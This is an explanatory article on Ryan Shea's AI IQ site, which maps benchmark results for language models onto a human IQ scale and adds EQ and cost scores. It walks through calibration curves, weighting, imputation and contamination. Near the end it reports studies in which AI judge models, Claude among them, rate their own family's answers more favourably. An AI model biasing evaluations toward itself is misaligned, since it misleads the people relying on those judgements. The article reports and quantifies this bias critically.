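# AI IQ, Ryan Shea's scale for scoring AI models in human IQ points

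## What AI IQ is and what an IQ score means

AI IQ is a website that gives AI models estimated scores on the same scale as human intelligence tests. Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, announced it on 12 May 2026. Its main chart places more than 50 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the standard bell curve of human IQ. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score at launch, an estimated IQ near 136, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

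Shea took the models' results on 12 public AI tests, converted each result into IQ points with a calibration curve (a conversion rule he set by hand), and averaged the points. The score does not come from an IQ test for humans, as the news outlet Digital Today pointed out. The site's documentation, quoted in the trade-press article *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale*, describes the IQ scale as "an intuitive frame of reference, not a claim of equivalence". Someone who sees 136 beside a model's name on a bell curve may still think it means the same as a person's 136. Whether that reading is fair depends on how a person gets such a score and on what the AI tests measure.

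### Shea and the site

Shea is best known as a co-founder of Stacks, a blockchain project built on top of Bitcoin, which he and Muneeb Ali started in 2013 under the name Blockstack. He told Fortune (2018) that the aim at the time was a "new decentralized Internet". His profile on the jobs site Wellfound lists five months as a software engineer at the medical-booking company Zocdoc in 2011, then five years as founder and co-chief executive of Hiro, the company behind Blockstack. He studied computer science and mechanical engineering at Princeton. On GitHub, he describes himself as founder and chief executive of a company named Opus and as an investor in Anchorage, OpenSea, Mercury and others. These profiles list no work in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. This matters because Shea uses his own judgement to convert test results into IQ values, rather than only reprinting other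 people's results.

Shea said he built the site to make it easier to judge which AI models are worth using, because benchmark tables and promotional phrases had become a poor guide, Digital Today reported. The site consists mostly of charts. Besides the bell curve, one chart tracks the progress of each company's leading models from October 2023 onward. Another plots IQ against "EQ", an estimate of emotional intelligence, and a third plots IQ against the cost of running a task of fixed size. A three-dimensional chart combines all three measures. Visitors can filter the charts by company, for instance to see only xAI's Grok models.

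Shea revised the site's text within about two weeks of the launch, so a score or rule from AI IQ applies only to the version it appeared in. The figures above are from the mid-May 2026 version.

### How a person gets an IQ score

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", and in the early twentieth century the score was a quotient. Psychologists divided a child's mental age, the age at which children typically pass the same tasks, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old had an IQ of 133. This method makes little sense for adults, since a forty-year-old does not perform measurably "older" than a thirty-year-old. Modern tests still call the score an IQ but no longer calculate it this way.

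IQ tests now compare a person with other people. One example is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, among the most widely used tests for adults. Pearson's *WAIS-5 Overview Brochure* describes the current edition, which the company published in 2024 for people aged 16 to 90. The overall IQ comes from seven subtests, which take about 45 minutes. On a test of this kind, the examiner converts each subtest result to a scaled score, adds these up, and looks up the total in a table for the person's age group.

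That table comes from the norm sample, a representative group of people who take the test so that the publisher knows how performance varies in the population. Pearson collected its sample in 2023 and 2024 and matched it to the latest census on five demographic variables. A total of 70 scaled points, for example, can be converted to an IQ score only by knowing how many people of the same age reach 70. Publishers also have to renew the sample from time to time because performance drifts. During the twentieth century, the raw results of many populations rose by about three IQ points per decade, so an old table gives a new test-taker too high a score.

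By convention, average performance for one's age gets a score of 100, and one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely results spread around their average, is worth 15 points. The conversion is

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person stands above or below the average of the norm sample. Someone who does better than 84% of people the same age stands one standard deviation above the average on a normal curve. So z is 1 and the IQ is 115. Someone who does better than only 16% has a z of −1 and an IQ of 85.

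In *The IQ Bell Curve Explained*, the psychologist Russell Warne, chief scientist of the test publisher RIOT IQ, notes that test makers deliberately design IQ tests so that scores follow a bell curve. About 68% of people then score between 85 and 115, about 95% between 70 and 130, and about 99.7% between 55 and 145.

GPT-5.5's launch score of 136 happens to be a number that Warne, in *What Does an IQ of 136 Mean*, works through for human test-takers. Subtract 100 and divide by 15, and z comes out at 2.4. The normal curve has a share of 0.9918 of its area below that point, which leaves 0.0082 above it. About 0.8% of people, or 1 in 122, score 136 or higher. The same arithmetic gives the rarity of any other score:

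| IQ | z | Share of people at or above | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 1 in 44 |
| 135 | 2.33 | 0.98% | 1 in 102 |
| 136 | 2.40 | 0.82% | 1 in 122 |
| 140 | 2.67 | 0.38% | 1 in 261 |
| 145 | 3.00 | 0.13% | 1 in 741 |

A single IQ test can't determine a person's exact rank in the population. Warne puts the typical error of the Wechsler test at 2.1 to 2.6 points, so a measured 136 is best read as a range from about 131 to 141. That range covers a large difference in rarity, since 1 person in 52 scores at least 131 but only 1 in 319 scores at least 141.

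The number also depends on which test produced it. The high-IQ society Mensa admits people at the 98th percentile, which Warne says corresponds to 130 on the current Stanford-Binet, 132 on an older version of it, and 148 on the Cattell scale, because some tests have used a standard deviation other than 15. Some online quizzes give precise-looking scores without a norm sample, and Warne writes that "without norms, the digits carry no information about where you actually stand". His employer sells a normed test and has an interest in this claim, but the claim follows from the definition of an IQ score. He was writing about people, and whether his remark also applies to AI models is disputed.

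### A rank and not an amount

An IQ score shows how a person ranks against other people, but not how much intelligence they have in absolute terms. Warne's *IQ Percentiles Explained* defines a percentile as the percentage of the norming population that scores below a given person, and an IQ score is a percentile written in other units. A person with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. The scale has no point that represents zero intelligence, and without one the ratio of two scores has no meaning.

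Differences between scores are harder to interpret. One in 2 people score at least 100 and about 1 in 2.7 score at least 105, while 1 in 102 score at least 135 and 1 in 261 score at least 140. Both steps are five points, but they may not reflect the same gain in ability. Some psychometricians have argued that IQ points do mark equal steps in ability. Others say that nobody knows, and that the cautious course is to trust only the order of the scores.

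Measures of AI have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* contrasts them with a thermometer. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, whereas a small increase in an AI test score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The essay concludes that no available measure of AI has a fixed unit. If that is right, converting scores to IQ points cannot solve the problem, since IQ points may not have a fixed unit either. A chart of the best models' IQ scores over time can then show that newer models do better than older ones, but the steepness of the line depends a good deal on the choice of scale.

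### What a benchmark is

Shea bases his scores on AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can compare models on the same tasks. These may be exam questions, visual puzzles or bugs to fix in a computer program, and the result is usually the percentage that the model gets right. MMLU, an older benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including anatomy and law.

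Humanity's Last Exam, one of the 12 benchmarks in AI IQ at launch, is a much harder set, and its organisers built it very differently from an IQ test. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One question asks for the closed syllables in a passage of Biblical Hebrew, based on recent scholarship about its pronunciation. The organisers tried every question on the leading AI models of the time and removed it if a model answered correctly. The makers of an IQ test choose a mix of easy and hard items to spread ordinary people out, whereas most people would presumably score close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam. A score of 40% on such a benchmark is the share of questions a model solved, while an IQ score expresses the share of people someone outperformed. AI IQ uses calibration curves to convert benchmark scores into IQ points.

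A benchmark's name can also suggest a broader ability than its tasks measure. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted in remarks quoted in Science News' 2024 article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, a model can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at the ability itself.

Two further weaknesses affect nearly every benchmark and any score computed from benchmarks. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are also available. A model that has met a question in training may repeat the answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis, a company that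 publishes its own combined index of AI models, rebuilt that index in October 2026 so that 60% of it rests on tests with private questions or withheld answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that this was the first version in which such tests made up the majority. Shea's method instead limits how many IQ points a model can earn on a benchmark that is easy to contaminate.

The other weakness is saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If one model gets 97% and another 98%, the difference may come down to luck or a few faulty questions, and a later, stronger model can score only slightly higher. Benchmark makers respond with harder material. In the same revision, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from one of its tests and added new ones. Human IQ tests also have an upper limit (160 on the fourth edition of the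 Wechsler scale), but so few people come near it that it seldom matters, whereas the best AI models routinely score near the top of a benchmark.

Supporters of the site say that one familiar scale makes models easier to compare than a dozen tables of benchmark results do. Others think models should take tests that people also take, as the technology writer Shubham Sharma suggested on X by asking why the models did not take an official Mensa-grade test. The strictest critics say an AI model has no IQ at all, because its abilities are too uneven for a number designed to rank people against each other.

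## How AI IQ turns benchmark results into one number

Shea's launch method, as VentureBeat described it in mid-May 2026, has four steps. He collects a model's published results on 12 benchmarks. He converts each result into an implied IQ, which is the value that the benchmark's calibration curve gives for that result. He averages the implied IQs within four groups of benchmarks, called dimensions: abstract, mathematical, programmatic and academic reasoning. The average of the four dimension scores is the composite IQ, the number next to a model's name on the bell curve:

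IQ = ¼ (IQ_Abstract + IQ_Math + IQ_Prog + IQ_Acad)

The last step in scoring a human IQ test is to look up the result in the norm sample's table. Shea reports the average without this step, so any comparison with people has to come from the calibration curves applied earlier.

### The 12 launch benchmarks

| Dimension | Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1 | Work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid |
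| Abstract | ARC-AGI-2 | Do the same with larger grids and several rules at once |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Solve unpublished problems, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve unpublished research-level problems |
| Mathematical | AIME | Solve problems from an American high-school competition |
| Mathematical | ProofBench | Write proofs that a computer can check step by step |
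| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs on a computer by typing commands |
| Programmatic | SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software |
| Programmatic | SciCode | Write code for calculations from scientific research |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-written questions from many fields |
| Academic | CritPt | Solve unpublished research-level problems in physics |
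| Academic | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |

The two ARC tests look most like a human IQ test. Each task shows the model two to five pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The model must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tasks need no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the model must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same form.

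ARC-AGI-2 exists because the older test had become easier to beat without much reasoning. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. The organisers also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and gave out roughly 10,000 scores on them, and each score revealed a little about the hidden answers. For the new version, Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two members of the public had solved.

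FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and OpenAI supports the project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, and a typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours. Shea's launch scores used this set, which had serious faults. In a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026, one day before the launch, Epoch said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. A month later Epoch released a corrected set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42% and the new total at 338. A model that correctly solves a problem with a wrong answer key loses the point, so scores on the old set probably understated what the best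 models could do.

ProofBench is most likely the benchmark of that name from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same test. The model receives a theorem in ordinary English and in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and has to write a proof in Lean. A computer checks every step, and there is no partial credit. One sample question in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) asks for a proof that there is a bounded continuous function that tends to zero, but no power of it has a finite integral. The model answered with 1/log(x + 2), which shrinks slowly enough, and about 60 lines of proof. The main leaderboard uses 100 private problems. Epoch AI notes that a model gets up to 40 turns on each and can search a library of known theorems and run code.

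AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is much easier to mark, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But its questions and answers circulate online after each contest, so they can also end up in a model's training data much more easily. The coding tests are marked by running the model's code. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a fix counts if the repaired program passes a set of checks. GPQA Diamond is a selection of questions from the larger GPQA set that Epoch AI describes as higher in quality. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%.

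Eight of the 12 benchmarks deal with advanced mathematics, science or software. Only the ARC tests avoid specialist knowledge, and there is no test of everyday vocabulary or memory, which human IQ tests have traditionally included. Shea's choice of benchmarks limits which abilities his score can reflect, regardless of the curves applied afterwards.

### From a percentage to an implied IQ

Shea cannot simply average the percentages, because the same percentage means very different things on different tests. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model, at its medium setting, solved 53% of the tasks on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. Guessing produces a score of 25% on GPQA Diamond, while a model needs 25 complete graduate-level proofs to score 25% on ProofBench.

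Someone has to choose which of a model's scores to use before converting it to an IQ. A preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, at an estimated cost of $200 per task. With far more computing power, at about $20,000 per task, it scored 88%. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% on its medium setting. All three are published scores for "o3", and any sensible curve would convert them to quite different implied IQs.

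A raw score can also reflect how a model behaves during a test as well as its ability. DeepSeek V4 scores only 16% on ProofBench, but Vals AI found that nearly all the proofs it submits are correct. It almost never submits one because it keeps searching and testing until its 40 turns run out. The calibration curve uses only the 16% score, so it can't separate this behavior from weak mathematical ability.

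The site calls these conversion rules "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", according to VentureBeat. Shea decides how many IQ points a score of 20%, 50% or 90% is worth, and he gives more points for the same percentage on a harder test. The usual alternative is to fit the curves to data. Epoch AI does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a scale with no link to human scores. It plots the real results of many models on each benchmark and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model at each level of the index. Shea's curves convert scores to a human scale, and the percentage that corresponds to an IQ of 120 can't be determined from data on AI models alone, so he relies on his own judgement.

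Shea's judgement of how many IQ points a test result is worth affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Suppose model X gets 60% on test A and 40% on test B, and model Y gets the reverse. If 20 percentage points are worth 15 IQ points on A and 10 on B, and both tests have the same weight, X comes out ahead. If the two values were swapped, Y would come out ahead.

The site listed its 12 benchmarks at launch and showed the shape of each curve in a pop-up window on its method. VentureBeat noted that Shea had not published the underlying data or the exact conversions, so a reader could follow the logic and estimate values from the pictures but could not reproduce a model's exact score. One user on X accused the site of a "complete lack of transparency", which goes too far given what it did disclose.

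### Compressed ceilings

Every curve has a ceiling, which is the implied IQ for a perfect score. Shea lowers the ceiling for benchmarks he considers easy or open to contamination, and leaves it higher for hard tests that are difficult to game. A perfect score on a public high-school contest is weak evidence of ability beyond that contest.

This example uses invented numbers to compare two possible curves for one benchmark. The curves are identical up to a score of 50%, which is worth an IQ of 100. Above that, the normal curve adds one IQ point per percentage point and the compressed curve adds 0.3.

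| Raw score | Implied IQ on the normal curve (invented) | Implied IQ on the compressed curve (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 70 |
| 25% | 85 | 85 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 125 | 107.5 |
| 90% | 140 | 112 |
| 100% | 150 | 115 |

On the compressed curve, the benchmark still separates weak models from average ones but has little effect on IQ at the top. An improvement from 90% to 100% adds three IQ points instead of ten.

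According to VentureBeat, compression keeps easy benchmarks from "inflating scores above 100". This probably means that an easy test can lift a model above 100, but not by much, as in the invented curve. Taken literally, it would mean that an easy test can never give a score above 100. That is possible, but models would then need high scores on the other tests to make up for it. If only AIME and GPQA Diamond were capped at 100, GPT-5.5 would need an average of about 142 on the other ten benchmarks to reach its composite of 136.

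Compressing a benchmark's scale with a low ceiling limits what a model can gain from it, and also pulls down the average of any model that does better elsewhere. Suppose a model has an implied IQ of 140 on both Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, and GPQA Diamond has a ceiling of 115. With a perfect score on GPQA Diamond, the model's academic score is (140 + 140 + 115) / 3, or 131.7. Without that test it would be 140. The perfect score therefore lowers the model's composite IQ by about two points.

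It follows that the composite has a ceiling of its own. A model with a perfect score on all 12 benchmarks gets the ceiling of each as its implied IQ, and its composite is the average of those ceilings, first within the dimensions and then across them. With invented ceilings:

- Abstract: 140 and 160, average 150
- Mathematical: 155, 165, 120 and 150, average 147.5
- Programmatic: 145, 135 and 140, average 140
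- Academic: 155, 160 and 120, average 145

The highest possible composite is then (150 + 147.5 + 140 + 145) / 4, or 145.6. No model could score higher on this version of the scale unless Shea raised a ceiling or added a harder test. The true ceilings in the launch version must average at least 136, since GPT-5.5 reached that score. Models are now close to the ceiling on some tests. In November 2026, the best models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so their implied IQ on that test would be just below Shea's ceiling.

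### The weights inside the average

The formula gives all four dimensions the same weight, so each makes up a quarter of the composite. Individual benchmarks have different weights because some dimensions contain more of them than others. The abstract dimension has two ARC tests, so each counts for 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the composite. By the same calculation, each of the four mathematics tests counts for 1/16. The programmatic and academic dimensions have three tests each, and each test counts for 1/12.

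| Dimension | Number of benchmarks | Weight of each benchmark | Extra implied IQ needed on one benchmark to raise the composite by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 2 | 1/8 (12.5%) | 8 points |
| Mathematical | 4 | 1/16 (6.25%) | 16 points |
| Programmatic | 3 | 1/12 (8.3%) | 12 points |
| Academic | 3 | 1/12 (8.3%) | 12 points |

An ARC test therefore has twice the weight of a mathematics test. This difference results from how many tests Shea put in each group. He might defend it on the ground that abstract puzzles are better evidence of general ability than another mathematics exam is. But if he added a third abstract test, the weight of ARC-AGI-1 would drop from 1/8 to 1/12, even if he thought it was as informative as before.

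Grouping also changes which models look good. A puzzle specialist with an implied IQ of 150 on both ARC tests and 120 on the other ten would get a composite of 127.5. So would a mathematics specialist with 150 on all four mathematics tests and 120 on the other eight, because each model has one dimension at 150 and three at 120. In a plain average of the 12 tests, the puzzle specialist would score 125 and the mathematics specialist 130. Grouping makes sense because without it, adding mathematics tests would give mathematics more weight, and four tests of related skills would count as four separate pieces of evidence. But someone has to decide which tests belong in which dimension. SciCode could reasonably count as science, and ProofBench involves writing in a programming language.

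These weights matter most where the models are close together. At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had a composite of about 132, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were both near 131, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was near 129. A difference of eight points of implied IQ on a single ARC test would produce the one-point gap between Opus 4.7 and the two models behind it. A modest change to one hand-set curve could close that gap if it affected the models differently. Raising the whole curve by eight points would raise the composites of all models with a score on that test equally, so their order would not change.

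The two FrontierMath sets together make up 1/8 of the composite, so if the faulty problems lowered a model's implied IQ by eight points on both sets, they lowered its composite by one point. That is small compared with the roughly 60 points between the best models of late 2023 and those of 2026 on Shea's chart, but it is as large as the gap between second and third place.

### When a model has no score

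More than 50 models and 12 benchmarks make over 600 possible results, but many do not exist because developers choose which tests to report and independent testers do not run every model. A model may even have a score on one test but not on a closely related one. ARC Prize, for instance, lists an ARC-AGI-2 score for Dots3-Note Preview but no ARC-AGI-1 score.

At launch, Shea gave a model a composite IQ only if it had scores in at least two of the four dimensions. He filled the remaining gaps with estimates, a practice called imputation. His rules lower the composite when results are missing so that, in the site's words, "missing coverage cannot make a model look better by omission". Simply averaging the available scores would reward developers for reporting only their strengths, since a model with excellent mathematics results and no others would get an excellent composite.

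An invented case shows the size of the effect. A model has dimension scores of 140, 135 and 130, and no results in the fourth dimension. The average of the three known scores is 135. If the site fills the gap with an estimate of 118, the composite becomes

(140 + 135 + 130 + 118) / 4 = 130.75

The model loses 4.25 points because nobody has tested it on one dimension. Among people, about 1 in 102 has an IQ of 135 or higher, and about 1 in 50 has an IQ of 130.75 or higher. A model with only the minimum two measured dimensions depends even more on estimates, which make up half of the inputs to its composite. If its known scores are 140 and 135 and both estimates are 118, its composite is 127.75.

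Omitting a test can help a model if the estimate is higher than the score the model would have got, so the claim that an omission can never help is too strong. Suppose the model in the first example is poor at the untested subject and would have scored 105. Its true composite would be 127.5, and the estimate of 118 gives it 3.25 points too many, so its developer benefits from leaving the test out. A cautious estimate makes this less common but cannot rule it out, because a model's results in three dimensions do not determine its result in the fourth.

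The same problem can arise within a dimension, where compressed ceilings make it worse. The strong model with 140 on two academic tests lost points even with a perfect score on the third, because that test had a ceiling of 115. If Shea averaged only the available tests, the model would score higher with no result on the third. Averaging all four dimensions does not prevent this, so he also has to fill in the missing test score with an estimate no higher than that test's ceiling.

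According to the site's text as of 28 May 2026, one way AI IQ can estimate a model's missing benchmark result is to use the score of its direct predecessor. This usually avoids overrating the new model, since newer versions tend to be better, but there are exceptions. In Vals AI's October 2026 results for ProofBench, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 51% and its successor, Grok 4.7, scored only 26%. If Grok 4.7 had not been tested, this method would have given it almost twice the score it actually earned.

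The same text includes a cap on estimates at the lower quartile, the value that separates the lowest quarter of a set of scores from the rest. In the invented set 110, 118, 125, 131 and 137, the lower quartile is 118, so an estimate can be no higher than 118, even though the middle score is 125. Shea evidently wants an estimate to be worse than a typical result, so that a developer has a reason to publish the real one. The drawback is that a new model may look weaker in its first weeks than it is. Its composite can rise by several points as testers publish more results, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

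### The revision of 28 May 2026

By 28 May 2026, sixteen days after the launch, Shea had expanded the method from 12 benchmarks to 18 and from four dimensions to five. The five were now fluid abstraction, mathematical, programmatic, critical and agentic, and none was called academic any more. "Fluid" refers to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge, which is also what Chollet and colleagues want the ARC tests to measure. In AI, "agentic" usually describes work in which a model uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps.

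Each of the five equal dimensions makes up a fifth of the composite. The eighteen tests do not divide evenly among them, so individual tests still have unequal weights. A test counts for 1/15 in a dimension with three tests and 1/20 in a dimension with four. If the mathematical dimension kept only its four launch tests, the weight of each would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

A single missing dimension also lowers the composite less than before. If a model has known scores of 140, 135, 135 and 130 and an estimate of 118 for the fifth dimension, its composite is 131.6. That is 3.4 points below the average of its known scores, compared with 4.25 points in the four-dimension example. However, six more benchmarks add at least 300 possible results for 50 models, and a newly added test is likely to have results for only some of them. The imputation rules may therefore matter more in the larger version,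 even though each estimated dimension has a smaller weight.

The revision could change a model's composite score even if the model stayed the same. Suppose a model scored 130, 135, 140 and 135 in the four launch dimensions, for a composite of 135. If the revision left those scores unchanged and the model scored 120 in a new fifth dimension, its composite would be 132, and a chart joining the two values would show a three-point decline. GPT-5.5's 136 from mid-May is therefore not comparable with a composite from 28 May or later. A later model's higher number could come from the model, the new tests or the new grouping. Separating these effects would require scoring the same models under both versions with the exact curves, but Shea had published only the curves' shapes at launch.

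## The emotional-intelligence and cost scores

AI IQ has separate EQ and cost scores because a model with a high composite IQ can still handle an upset customer badly or cost too much to run. When AI IQ launched in mid-May 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the highest EQ, near 132, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were slightly behind on EQ, although GPT-5.5 led on IQ.

Shea calculates the EQ from two ratings. One comes from EQ-Bench 3, in which an AI judge compares how models handle emotional situations, and the other from Text Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. He converts each rating into EQ points along a line of straight segments, much like the calibration curves for IQ, and takes the plain average:

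EQ = ½ (EQ_EQ-Bench + EQ_Arena)

Both ratings are Elo scores, which are computed from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. The method comes from chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo system, two models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a 100-point lead raises the stronger model's to 64%. Kargi and Salinas (2026) point out in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that only differences between Elo scores are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model would leave the expected scores unchanged. But Shea converts the rating itself, so the same addition would raise every model's EQ.

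### Role-plays with an AI judge

In most EQ-Bench 3 tasks, the model takes part in a conversation about a problem such as a relationship conflict, a parenting difficulty or tension at work. Before it replies, it must write down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling. In other tasks, it reads a transcript and analyses the interaction between the people in it.

A second AI model then compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario. According to EQ-Bench, this judge is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Because judges tend to favour length, a program shortens long transcripts before the comparison. The judge uses eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the reply supports or challenges the person as the scene requires. For each criterion, it decides which transcript is better and by how much. The program then turns all the comparisons into an Elo score.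 The public leaderboard also has columns for traits such as warmth and moralising, which do not affect the Elo score.

EQ-Bench's documentation warns that a single AI judge may be biased and says the benchmark does not aim to provide an absolute definition of EQ.

### Votes by people

Text Arena is a leaderboard run by Arena, a company that lets the public compare AI models. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method related to Elo, and can adjust them for style so that AI models gain less from long or heavily formatted answers.

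Human volunteers vote instead of an AI judge, which removes the problem of a Claude model judging other Claude models. But Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* argues that open platforms of this kind probably over-represent tech-savvy users. *HUMAINE* presents a rival ranking with recruited participants, but its argument is plausible because people who choose to spend time comparing chatbots are unlikely to be typical users.

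### Whether this is emotional intelligence

In psychology, "ability emotional intelligence" means skill at recognising, understanding and managing one's own and other people's emotions, according to *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* A common version, the four-branch model, divides it into perceiving emotions, understanding them, using them to guide thought, and managing them. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* describes these branches as distinct abilities that can each be measured.

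EQ-Bench 3 plausibly measures part of emotional intelligence. A model that handles the role-plays well has to work out what people feel from what they write and respond in a way that helps. It does not have to read faces or tone of voice, and nobody can check what it says about its own feelings. The test has no answer key, so the score depends on what Claude considers an emotionally intelligent reply.

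Text Arena is much further from the psychologists' concept of emotional intelligence. A visitor who asks for a spreadsheet formula and votes for the one that works isn't judging empathy. Half of the EQ therefore measures general popularity, which depends on correctness and clear writing as well as warmth and tact. "Conversational quality" would be a more accurate name for the composite, which is still useful for assessing a model that will talk to customers.

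An earlier version of EQ-Bench, which asked models to predict how strongly characters in a dialogue would feel various emotions, had trouble separating emotional skill from general ability. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the benchmark's scores and those on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together exactly. Version 3 uses role-plays, a very different task, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to it. But the figure does show that a test about emotions may largely reproduce a ranking by general ability.

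Even a test much closer to the psychologists' model may not justify a single score. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) uses 200 real conversations between 11 people and various AI models. The participants recorded how they felt and what kind of reply they wanted at each turn, and 11 models then tried to predict this. The models' rankings on different skills were largely independent. Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a person would prefer (65% correct, against 50% for guessing), but the worst at predicting yes-or-no answers about how the person wanted the model to behave. When asked what had felt off in the conversations people rated lower, it was almost never right. The study had only 11 participants, but a single EQ of 132 is hard to reconcile with a model ranking first on one skill and last on another.

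### The penalty for Anthropic models

Shea acknowledges on his site that a Claude judge may favour Anthropic's models. At launch he subtracted 200 Elo points from every Anthropic model's EQ-Bench rating before converting it to EQ, and in the 28 May 2026 version he subtracted 300. He did not adjust the Arena rating because it comes from human votes.

With d = 200, the Elo formula gives 76%, and with d = 300 it gives 85%. So the launch penalty assumes that if an Anthropic model and a rival were equally good, the Claude judge would give the Anthropic model about 76% of the wins instead of 50%. The later penalty assumes 85%. (This takes the points to have their usual Elo spacing. EQ-Bench's software also produces a normalised rating, on which a point could be worth more or less.)

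The penalty's effect on a model's EQ depends on how Shea converts Elo points to EQ points. At a hypothetical rate of 20 Elo points to one EQ point, the launch penalty would lower the EQ-Bench half by ten points and the composite by five. The later penalty would lower the composite by 7.5, so an Anthropic model could lose 2.5 EQ points between the two versions without any change in its replies or the judge's verdicts.

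Some correction is reasonable, because there is direct evidence that Claude judges favour Claude models. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had people rate 5,364 answers from nine models, then had the same models rate them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own answers higher scores than other models' answers that people had rated equally good. It also favoured answers from two older Claude models. The difference was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.9 and 1, but the best models' scores were about that close together.

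Such a bias is easy to overestimate, because a Claude judge might rank Claude models first when they really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem with four families of openly available models. When each judge's treatment of its own family was compared with its treatment of the others, Qwen judges looked strongly biased and Yi judges hardly at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. A fairer measure compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. On that measure, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

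Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026) made a similar comparison using medical answers and included two newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Each of eight models ranked the answers of all eight without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. In conversations with simulated patients, which are closer to EQ-Bench's role-plays, the average difference was 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

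These results can be put on the same scale as Shea's penalties. A model in a field of eight has seven rivals, so a rise of 1.22 positions means beating 1.22 more of them, or 17 percentage points more wins. If the models would otherwise be evenly matched, the Elo formula gives these rough equivalents:

| Source of the figure | Extra wins for the favoured model | Elo equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues, same family | 3.4 to 8.4 points | 24 to 59 |
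| Ansari and colleagues, own conversations | 7.6 to 8.9 points | 53 to 62 |
| Ansari and colleagues, own single answers | 17 points | 126 |
| Shea's launch penalty | 26 points | 200 |
| Shea's penalty on 28 May | 35 points | 300 |

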